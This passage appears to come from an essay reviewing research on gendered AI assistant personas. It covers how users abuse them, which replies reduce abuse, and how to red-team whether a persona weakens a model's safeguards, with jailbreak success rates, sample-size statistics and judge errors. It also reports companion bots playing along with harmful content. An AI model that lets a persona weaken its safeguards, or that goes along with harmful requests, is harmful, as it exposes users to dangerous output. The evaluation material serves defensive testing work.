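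### Whether abusers should set the terms

A company that withdraws a female character because users harass her seems to be giving in to the harassers. Advising a company to do this resembles telling women to use gender-neutral names online, which asks them to hide their gender instead of dealing with the people who harass them.

The comparison fails in one respect, because a persona has no career to protect and so loses nothing, unlike a woman who hides her name. But real people could still lose out if a female character is removed, including users who like the character and girls who might have learned physics from a confident female tutor. Lima and Morisseau cite an experiment by Winkle and colleagues in which feminist behaviour made a robot more credible to girls and reduced gender bias among boys. The loss therefore depends on what the character was doing, and would be small for a coy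 receptionist.

The objection also doesn't apply to changing how the character replies. A female assistant that refuses a sexual demand and goes back to work hasn't been removed, and the harasser hasn't got what he wanted.

Lima and Morisseau object instead that redesigns let technology companies improve their image with little effort. They cite a 2023 survey by the Fawcett Society, a British charity that campaigns for women's rights, in which 72% of women in technology jobs said they had experienced sexism at work. This is a good reason to distrust a press release about a reprogrammed assistant, but it doesn't show that the reprogramming fails.

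### Neutral voices and free choice

In *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022) tested whether people hear a gender-ambiguous voice as ambiguous. Their 343 participants heard an assistant speak in a female, male or ambiguous voice, then rated the voice's gender on a scale. Of the 113 who heard the ambiguous voice, fewer than a quarter chose the midpoint, and most leaned slightly towards female or male.

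People who thought the topic was feminine also tended to hear the voice as more feminine. Mooshammer and Etzrodt interpret this as an effect of context. But the topic they assigned had no significant effect by itself, so hearing the voice as feminine might instead have made the topic seem feminine.

Participants rated the ambiguous voice between the male and female voices on stereotypically feminine traits such as warmth. They rated it lowest of the three on stereotypically masculine, task-related traits, though only the difference from the female voice was significant in the main test. A neutral voice may therefore make an assistant seem slightly less capable.

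The experiment didn't measure abuse. The best available hint comes from Silvervarg and colleagues, whose androgynous maths character drew an amount of abuse between those of the female and male versions.

A company's statement that its assistant has no gender seems to have little effect on users. When asked about its gender in 2021, Siri answered that it was "gender-less, like cacti and certain species of fish". Abercrombie and colleagues collected 39,123 reviews and forum posts and used software to find the pronouns that referred to each assistant.

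| Assistant | Where people wrote | "She" or "her" | "He" or "him" | "It" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | Amazon reviews | 70% | 0% | 27% |
| Alexa | Google Play reviews | 77% | 0.1% | 20% |
| Alexa | Reddit | 75% | 0.5% | 20% |
| Siri | Reddit | 81% | 6% | 11% |
| Google Assistant | Google Play reviews | 37% | 6% | 55% |
| Google Assistant | Reddit | 11% | 4% | 80% |

These are shares of pronouns, so a reviewer who wrote "she" ten times counts ten times. Even so, the contrast on Reddit is large. Google Assistant, like Alexa, had a female voice by default, but people there mostly called it "it". Its name is the obvious difference, although the products and their users differed in other ways too. A designer who wants users to think of an assistant as a tool should probably start with the name and not rely on an unusual voice.

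Apple instead announced in March 2021 that users would pick Siri's voice during set-up. Until 2021, the default voice was female in 17 of 21 languages, including American English. Apple later added a gender-ambiguous English voice. Accenture had created a synthetic non-binary voice in 2020.

It is unclear whether most voice assistants still start with a female voice in 2026, because nobody seems to have published a recent survey of their settings. Journalists' accounts are not a reliable guide. Blakemore (2024) still describes Siri as defaulting to a woman's voice three years after Apple's announcement, in the National Geographic article *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?* Blakemore attributes the female default to customers' preferences, so the main commercial risk of dropping it is displeasing those customers. Letting users choose mostly avoids that risk, because people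 who want a woman's voice can have one.

Apple has apparently never released figures on abuse before and after it removed Siri's default female voice. There is no strong reason to expect a drop, since someone who enjoys harassing a female voice can still select one. The better argument for removing the default is that Apple no longer presents a woman as the natural choice for a servant.

Designers could also change the pitch of an assistant's voice. UKRI's *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias* reports that, in data from 700 people, lower-pitched voices sounded more aggressive, and even a slight drop in pitch had a large effect. The researchers hoped that a suitable pitch might discourage abuse and were starting to test this, but an assistant that sounds aggressive would have drawbacks in most products.

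### Replies that people approve of

In 2018 Cercas Curry and Rieser sent 35 prompts, based on real users' harassment, to a range of chatbots and sorted the 689 replies. Commercial assistants often said they didn't understand or offered search results. Siri most often told people off for sexual insults, to which it had previously replied "I'd blush if I could".

Flirtation was hard to eliminate. The researchers trained one chatbot on text without profanity, but many of its answers still seemed flirtatious. It replied to "I love watching porn" with "Please tell me more about that!" That reply would be harmless in most conversations, so designers have to test replies in context.

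Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, asked 472 crowd workers which replies to abuse would be acceptable in a workplace. On a scale from 0 to 1, polite refusal had the highest average (0.480), while flirtation (0.344) and insulting the user back (0.341) had the lowest. Jokes (0.429), rebukes (0.423) and changing the subject (0.414) fell in between. Individual ratings varied far more than these averages.

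People aged 25 to 34 ranked jokes second, while people over 44 ranked them last. Avoiding a direct answer did best after sexual demands but poorly after questions about gender or sexuality. At the time, Alexa politely refused in only 2% of cases and Cortana in 17%.

UKRI also reports that people rate replies lower when the assistant has a female voice, possibly because they find it less acceptable for a woman to object. The evidence probably comes from Leisten and Rieser's *Voice Assistants’ Response Strategies to Sexual Harassment and Their Relation to Gender*, in which 77 people rated polite refusals and flirtatious replies in female and male synthetic voices. The overall difference between the voices narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

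Leisten and Rieser put more weight on an interaction between the voice's gender and the type of reply (p = 0.045). They write that people preferred refusal to flirtation from the male voices but had no clear preference with the female ones. However, under the coding the paper states, their printed estimates imply almost no preference between the two replies from the male voices, and ratings about 0.06 lower for refusal than for flirtation from the female voices. Either the description or the estimates must be wrong, so the study is a weak basis for designing different replies for female and male voices.

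### Replies that reduce abuse

Approval ratings come from onlookers rather than the abusers who need to stop. A 2020 experiment by Chin, Molefi and Yi, probably the source of the "10% to 44%" citation, came closer to measuring the effect on abusers. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) describes the experiment as having participants play the part of abusers. Empathetic replies did best at producing emotions that may reduce aggression, while retaliating made little difference. But people who insult a chatbot on instruction may not be angry with it, and feeling guilty in a laboratory doesn't mean that someone would stop.

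Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, studied how real users behaved after a chatbot responded to their offensive messages. Their chatbot, an Alexa Prize entry, recorded 13,276 conversations with offensive messages between May and August 2020. When it detected an offensive message, it selected a type of reply to use for the rest of the conversation. The researchers then counted how many conversations contained another offensive message.

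| Reply | Example | Conversations with more abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Polite avoidance | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 91.8% |
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 95.2% |
| Avoidance and a new topic | The same, then a question about music | 46.6% |
| Mild rebuke and a new topic | "That is a very suggestive thing to say", then a question about music | 47.1% |
| Empathy and a new topic | "Sorry to disappoint", then a question about music | 43.2% |

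Introducing a new topic halved the rate of repeat offenses. Users who offended again after a new topic waited about seven turns on average, whereas without one they nearly always did so in their next message. Those who stopped offending after a new topic kept talking for about 13 more turns. A question about music, for example, gives users something else to answer, while a bare refusal leaves them to decide what comes next.

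Crowd workers rated polite refusal highest, but when the bot politely declined and said nothing more, about nine in ten users continued the abuse.

The rebuke did about as well as polite avoidance. They differed by 0.5 points, with a margin of error of a little over three points, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Lima and Morisseau warn that people may resent a lecture from a machine and become more abusive. This mild rebuke had no such effect, but a longer one might. One example of a longer rebuke is an Alexa feature that Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released in March 2024, which explains why a remark is sexist and gives data on the harm of verbal abuse.

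Li and colleagues worry that polite avoidance, even if it works, teaches users that harassment of women passes without comment. Their figures suggest that designers can have an assistant object briefly and then change the subject without provoking more abuse.

Empathy's advantage of about 3.5 points is less certain, because it was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rate fell to 40.6% when the bot added the user's name to avoidance and a new topic, but it could use a name only if the user had volunteered one, and people who introduce themselves may be politer anyway. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), an earlier paper about the same chatbot, also found that names helped with avoidance, but they made matters worse when the bot asked users why they had made the offensive remark.

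The published paper by Li and colleagues reports how accurately they detected abuse, although Leisten and Rieser object that it doesn't. The filter that triggered the experiment was right 91.7% of the time, and the one that counted further offences was right 82.6% of the time, so some of the offences it counted were harmless. These errors could shift all the rates, but they can hardly explain a drop from 92% to 47%.

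The study tested only one assistant, with Alexa's female voice, so it can't show whether the same replies would work for a male character. It also didn't follow users after the conversation ended, and a user who accepted a question about music might have been just as abusive the next day. A smaller gap is that the competition's rules prevented Li and colleagues from testing jokes.

### Ending the conversation

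Ending a chat stops the abuse in that chat by definition, so it would appear completely effective by Li and colleagues' measure. A fair test would check whether the person comes back and behaves better. Anthropic's feature for ending chats lets users start a new conversation at once or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The company has apparently not published data on how the feature affects abuse.

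Evidence from robots gives mild support for withdrawing from abusive interactions. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite work in which withdrawing helped to restrain aggression towards a robot. But when the cathedral robot cut off a group of visitors, it received a sexual insult in response. Anthropic's models end a chat only as a last resort after attempts to redirect it have failed, or if the user asks them to. Trying redirection first seems sensible given how well changing the topic works.

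### A bank assistant

Few people choose a bank for its chatbot's personality, so a bank would lose little by dropping a female persona. Judging by the pronouns people use for Google's assistant, a name like "Bank Assistant" would probably do more than an ambiguous voice to keep customers from assigning the chatbot a gender. Some customers would still imagine one. In *How Can I Help You?*, Pinelli, Sarda and Bry (2023) found that people expect even ungendered agents to be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones.

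The benefit would be modest too. Bradesco's figures imply about one offensive message for every 4,500 interactions, so halving the abuse would prevent about one message per 9,000 interactions. That is still around 47,000 messages a year, which matters if employees have to read them.

A bank's chatbot can respond to abuse more easily than an entertainment chatbot can, because it always has a relevant topic to return to. It can object briefly and then redirect the customer, as in "I won't respond to that. Do you want to see your recent payments?" Ending the chat is riskier, since a customer who swears because a card has stopped working still needs the card. Passing that customer to a human agent may solve the problem, but the abuse can then hurt the agent. The bank could warn the customer first and let the agent see what was said.

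### A tutor for children

There is more reason to keep a female character for a tutor, particularly in a subject where girls see few women. Classmates may also be listening when a student talks to the tutor. Offering several tutors of different genders would avoid presenting women as the only helpers.

Rebukes may not be enough to stop children abusing a character. Cercas Curry and Rieser cite one study in which rebukes failed to reduce abuse of characters in educational software and another in which they reduced hate speech on Twitter. A short, calm objection followed by the next exercise is a reasonable default. Asking "Why did you say that?" mostly led to more abuse from Alexa's users. The question sounds like good teaching, but nobody seems to have tried it on pupils.

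Ending the session after abuse has an extra drawback for a children's tutor, because a child who dislikes fractions would soon learn to use abuse to avoid them. Pausing for a minute or two and then returning to the same exercise removes most of that incentive. Sexual remarks from a young child may also be a sign that something is wrong, so the tutor needs a way to alert a responsible adult, whatever voice it has.

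### An adult companion

The fourth premise is the difficult one for companion bots. Removing female characters would take away much of what customers pay for, since a user who wants a girlfriend will not accept a genderless assistant. Sexual talk may be welcome, so a filter that treats it as abuse would penalize people for using the bot normally.

The designer can still decide what the character does when a user is cruel to it. *Illusions of Intimacy* found that companion bots tended to play along after users introduced harmful content. A bot could step out of the role, ask whether the user wants to continue the story, and offer a different scene, instead of begging the user not to delete it. That would let the fantasy writer continue while giving someone who is berating a partner a chance to stop.

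No one knows whether it would work. The users in Li and colleagues' study were strangers talking to a bot that Alexa had picked at random, and a question about music may not distract someone who is angry with a character they have known for a year. The operator could find out by randomly varying the replies and following users for several weeks, counting abuse inside a story separately from abuse of the companion itself.

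## Testing whether a persona weakens a model's safeguards

A company needs to know whether its assistant's character makes the model's safeguards easier to bypass, whether it keeps the character or redesigns it. Published safety results are a poor guide because evaluators usually test models without a persona. For example, one attack had a 2% success rate against the plain Llama 2 7B, but Park and colleagues found a 58% success rate after changing only the system prompt.

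*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats a success rate as an estimate of the chance that an attack on a given system will work. That chance depends on the attacker's goals, the rules for judging success and the system's configuration, including its system prompt. Comparing two success rates makes sense only if they accurately estimate comparable things.

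Evaluators can easily skew a comparison between personas by trying each request more times on one than on the other. If a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 40% of the time. An evaluator who tried each request ten times on a young persona and once on an older one, and counted any success, could find an eightfold difference between two equally safe systems.

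### Matched personas

To isolate the effect of gender or age, an evaluator can write one character description and change only the gender or age cue. The character's job, manner and audience stay the same, as does everything the prompt says about the user. A basic test has seven conditions.

| Condition | Why include it |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | Gives the plain model's success rate |
| Neutral instructions of similar length | Shows the effect of having any instructions |
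| Character with no stated gender or age | Shows the effect of having a character |
| Woman aged 25 | Compare with the man of 25 for gender, and the woman of 55 for age |
| Man aged 25 | Compare with the man of 55 for age |
| Woman aged 55 | Compare with the man of 55 for gender |
| Man aged 55 | Completes the set |

The names "Doris" and "Chloe" both suggest a woman, but of different ages. To help separate the effects of age and gender, the evaluator can state the gender outright or use several names for each character.

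Voice needs a separate test. In many voice assistants, a language model writes the reply and other software reads it aloud, so changing the voice can't change the answer unless the model's instructions change too. A model that produces speech directly might behave differently with a different voice. The evaluator should test such a model with several voices for each gender and age, because Han and colleagues found, when they varied the user's voice, that even two women's voices can produce different results.

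Every condition receives the same harmful requests. Replaying attacks prepared against the plain model, as Park and colleagues did, isolates the persona's effect. But a real attacker can adapt to the character, for instance by appealing to its life story, so replayed attacks may understate the danger. In a second round, testers could spend equal time attacking each persona, in random order so that practice doesn't favour one of them.

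The attacks should also have a moderate chance of success. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that an attack with a 90% chance of success against both a safe and an unsafe model provides no evidence about which is which. Similarly, an attack that works against every persona is useless for comparing them.

Testing a persona reliably takes several wordings. Across Park and colleagues' ten paraphrases, the success rates for a single personality had a standard deviation of 4.5 to 7.9 percentage points. If the standard deviation is 7 points, two equally safe personas with one wording each will typically differ by about 10 points (7 × √2). With ten wordings each, the typical difference falls to about 3 points. Pairing each female version with an otherwise identical male version should reduce it further, because an odd phrase then affects both.

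The test also needs harmless requests. Some of these, such as a question about storing bleach safely, should resemble dangerous ones. Without harmless requests, a persona that refuses everything would look perfect. The evaluator should record refusals separately from ignorance that is part of the role. An art student character who says it knows nothing about chemistry hasn't refused, and might answer if the user asked it to drop the role.

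### How many attempts

Suppose the older persona has a success rate of 10% and the younger one 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent attempts needed per persona is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1275) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 50 attempts per persona, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 12%.

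Rarer failures require much larger tests. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes nearly 4,700 attempts per persona. A small test may also find no failures even though the model sometimes fails. Kaur calculates that if the true failure rate is 1%, 299 independent requests are enough to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. If the rate is 0.1%, the evaluator needs about 3,000.

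Testing both personas on the same requests can greatly reduce the number of requests needed, because some are easy or hard whatever the persona. Here is an invented result for 280 requests.

| | Worked on the older persona | Failed on the older persona |
|---|---|---|
| Worked on the younger persona | 22 | 20 |
| Failed on the younger persona | 6 | 232 |

The success rates are again 15% and 10%. McNemar's test, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses to compare models on the same prompts, ignores the 254 requests that gave the same result on both personas. It uses only the 20 and the 6:

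(20 − 6)² ÷ (20 + 6) ≈ 7.5

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. An ordinary comparison of 42 successes with 28, which ignores the pairing, gives only about 3.2. But if the results on the two personas were unrelated, the evaluator would need nearly 700 requests even with pairing.

Repeating requests doesn't create independent evidence. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of healthcare systems, pools 100 trials that it acknowledges come from 20 scenarios replayed on five models. Sending 68 requests under ten wordings of a persona produces 680 attempts, but if the wording never changed a request's result, the 680 attempts would contain no more information than 68.

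Making many comparisons also increases the risk of false alarms. The seven conditions allow 21 pairwise comparisons, so even if no conditions differed, the evaluator should expect about one significant result at the 5% level. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by 21, which raises the requirement without pairing from 680 attempts per condition to about 1,310. If the evaluator instead chooses three comparisons in advance, the requirement is about 910.

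The same attempts can be used to compare both gender and age. With 340 attempts against each of the four gendered characters, there are 680 for women and 680 for men, and also 680 for each age group. But testing whether youth matters more for women than for men takes about four times as many attempts as detecting a gender or age difference of the same size. A small test could therefore miss a weakness specific to young women.

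### The State Sensitivity Indicator

Park and colleagues propose a single number for how much a model's safeguards vary with its system prompt:

State Sensitivity Indicator = 1 − 2 × standard deviation of the success rates

The calculation includes the plain model and expresses the success rates as fractions between 0 and 1. The standard deviation of such fractions can't exceed 0.5, so doubling it keeps the indicator between 0 and 1. An indicator of 1 means that every version has the same success rate.

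For Llama 2 7B, the rates under one attack were 2%, 14%, 58%, 16%, 10% and 44%, averaging 24%. The squared differences from that average are 0.0484, 0.0100, 0.1156, 0.0064, 0.0196 and 0.0400, which add up to 0.24. Dividing by six gives 0.04, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is 0.20. The indicator is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

A model can get a high score and still be unsafe. A model that fails every time scores a perfect 1, because the attack's success rate is the same for every persona. Vicuna 7B had the best score of the seven models in the same experiment, 0.977, although the attack succeeded 94% to 98% of the time. Llama 2 7B had the lowest score, but the attack succeeded less often with its worst persona than with Vicuna's best.

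The indicator also doesn't distinguish personas that make a model safer from those that make it less safe. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.621, largely because some personas made it safer. Chance lowers the score too. If six personas all had a true success rate of 79% and the evaluator tested each with a different set of 50 requests, the indicator would average about 0.9. Llama 3 8B, with an average rate of about 79%, scored 0.881, so its apparent sensitivity could be mostly noise, although using the same requests for every persona should have reduced that noise.

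Park and colleagues intend the indicator to supplement the success rate. An operator choosing a character would learn more from the success rates for the plain model, the proposed persona and the worst of the persona's paraphrases.

### Errors by automated judges

Evaluators usually have a language model judge thousands of replies. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that such a judge applies the evaluator's definition of harm imperfectly. The main danger in comparing personas is that the judge might make different errors on different personas.

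Suppose two personas each give unsafe answers to 10% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of them. It also wrongly flags 2% of the older persona's safe answers and 8% of the younger one's, perhaps because it mistakes a playful tone for compliance. The measured rates are then

older: 10% × 90% + 90% × 2% = 10.8%

younger: 10% × 90% + 90% × 8% = 16.2%

That is a gap of more than five points between equally safe personas, and a larger sample would only make the false result look more certain. Removing names and pronouns from the replies before judging helps, but it doesn't remove differences in tone. People should also label a random sample of replies from each persona, because judgements can be accurate on average but poor for one persona.

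Off-the-shelf safety filters are a riskier choice for companion bots. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on behaviour such as manipulation, control, infidelity and disregard for the user. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored zero in all four categories, even when given a description of what to look for. Claude Sonnet 5, the general model used as the paper's judge, agreed closely with human labels (0.95 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

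### Long conversations

Testing only a character's first reply misses most of the failures that Liao and colleagues found. They created 1,300 settings, each combining a simulated user, a companion character and a situation. One language model played the user and pressed the companion towards a particular kind of harmful behaviour. Each of ten models played the companion, with access only to its character and the conversation so far.

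The average share of conversations with unsafe behaviour rose from 9.8% with one reply to 19.7% with three, 25.1% with five and 28.1% with seven. In the seven-reply conversations, 84% of the failures began after the first reply. At seven replies, the share was 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

Every reply is another chance to fail, so these figures don't necessarily mean that a long conversation weakens a model's safeguards. The paper's figures imply that about 5% of the seven-reply conversations failed at the first reply. Among conversations that were still safe, about 6% failed at each of the second and third replies, 5% at each of the fourth and fifth, and 3% at each of the last two. But the safer models made up a larger share of the remaining conversations, which could hide a growing risk within a single model.

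The benchmark can't isolate the effect of a character's gender or age either, because Liao and colleagues tailored each character to its user. An evaluator could adapt it by keeping the user and situation fixed and changing one cue in the character. But the simulated user is also a language model, and it might treat a female companion differently, for instance by pressing her harder. A fixed script prevents this, although its later messages may not fit the companion's replies. Running the test with both the simulated user and the script would help separate the companion's behaviour from the simulated user's.

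Testing the finished product can also reveal problems that testing the model alone would miss. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) connected nine simulated users to Replika. Each had a condition such as depression or an eating disorder, or belonged to the misogynistic "incel" subculture. Because companion apps often treat new accounts differently, the researchers first built up a history of ordinary conversation. They then ran 25 risky scenarios of up to 15 turns and judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful.

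Replika was set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode according to the simulated user's gender, so differences between the modes could come from the user rather than the companion. A matched test would give each simulated user both companions, on separate accounts with the same history. Both benchmarks used text, so neither measures the effect of a companion's voice.

### Measuring the attempt rate

To find out whether a persona attracts attacks, the operator must randomly assign real users to personas. Each user should keep the same persona throughout the test, and all personas should launch together with the same publicity. The operator should analyze all users in their original groups, even those who later leave or switch personas, because otherwise the groups may no longer be comparable.

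The outcome should be the share of users who attack at least once within a fixed period, because one person can skew a count of hostile messages. Suppose 50 users attack each of two personas. Each sends two hostile messages, except for one user of the younger persona, who sends 400. The younger persona then receives 498 hostile messages and the other 100, nearly five times as many from the same number of attackers. Repeated attacks are worth recording as a separate result.

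Consent is difficult because warning participants that researchers are studying attacks would discourage some attacks. A reasonable compromise is to ask adults to join a study of different assistant characters, explain that staff may read a sample of conversations, and reveal the full purpose afterwards. Anyone who declines should still be able to use the product. People who agree may be better behaved than those who refuse, so the study may underestimate how often users as a whole attempt attacks, but random assignment still allows a fair comparison between personas.

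Most of the analysis needs only the assigned persona and whether each user attacked. Reviewers need some text to check the detector's errors, including a sample of messages it didn't flag. The operator can remove names, restrict access and delete the text after the check. Before real users use the personas, the operator should also test offline how often attacks succeed against each one, and drop any that badly weakens the safeguards.

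### Ranking personas by expected successes

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and propose a similar way of combining the two rates:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × how common such requests are in real use

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. These requests made up 0.05% and 0.14% of real conversations, so the calibrated failure rates are about 1 and 7 per 100,000 conversations. The formula counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, although some of those answers may be harmless. It also assumes that real requests are as hard to refuse as the benchmark's.

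Relying on the second assumption could rank personas in the wrong order. In an invented example, attacks from a standard list succeed 10% of the time against both personas, but the female persona draws more casual attackers, whose attempts are clumsier. Each attacker tries once.

| | Female persona | Male persona |
|---|---|---|
| Users who attack | 2% | 1% |
| Success rate on the standard list | 10% | 10% |
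| Success rate of users' own attacks | 4% | 8% |
| Successes per 100,000 users, predicted from the standard list | 200 | 100 |
| Successes per 100,000 users, from users' own attacks | 80 | 80 |

The female persona looks twice as risky on the standard list, but both personas allow 80 successful attacks. The operator can find out why by replaying the attacks made on each persona against the other. If the attacks made on the female persona also succeed 4% of the time against the male one, her attackers are less skilled and the safeguards are equally strong.

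Errors in both rates carry over into the ranking. If the attempt rate is uncertain by 10% of its value and the success rate by 20%, their product is uncertain by about 22%, so a 10% difference between two personas doesn't clearly show which should rank higher. Yu and colleagues criticise benchmarks for usually omitting such margins of error. They also found that only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity. An operator should rank severe failures separately, since one set of usable instructions for a weapon matters more than many rude jokes.

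### Legal limits on testing child-coded personas

A child-coded persona is one with cues that suggest a minor. Evaluators can usually test such a persona with requests about fraud or privacy, but testing whether it will take part in sexual role-play may produce illegal material, and a research purpose is not automatically a defence.

Britain has begun to address this problem. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office acknowledged that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing whether AI could produce child abuse images and certain other illegal pornography. Sections 111 and 112 of the resulting *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let ministers create defences for testers they authorise. That power came into force on 29 June 2026.

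The power does not permit testing until ministers have made regulations, which Parliament has to approve, and then authorised particular testers. They do not appear to have made any regulations yet. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Ministers will be able to attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and the regulations may make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine.

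The planned defence could matter for chatbots as well as image generators. The offences it can cover include publishing obscene articles and sending indecent messages over a public network. McGlynn and colleagues think these older laws could apply to role-play that simulates child abuse. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates a narrower offence concerning child abuse image generators, which, according to the UK Government's factsheet, targets people who optimise models to produce such images.

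An evaluator without authorisation should leave sexual requests out of tests of child-coded personas and take legal advice on the rest, since other countries have different rules. The evaluator can still test some safeguards without generating abusive content. For example, they can submit non-sexual character descriptions with a stated age, a school year or a childlike picture, and check whether the platform recognises the character as a minor and blocks romantic and adult modes.
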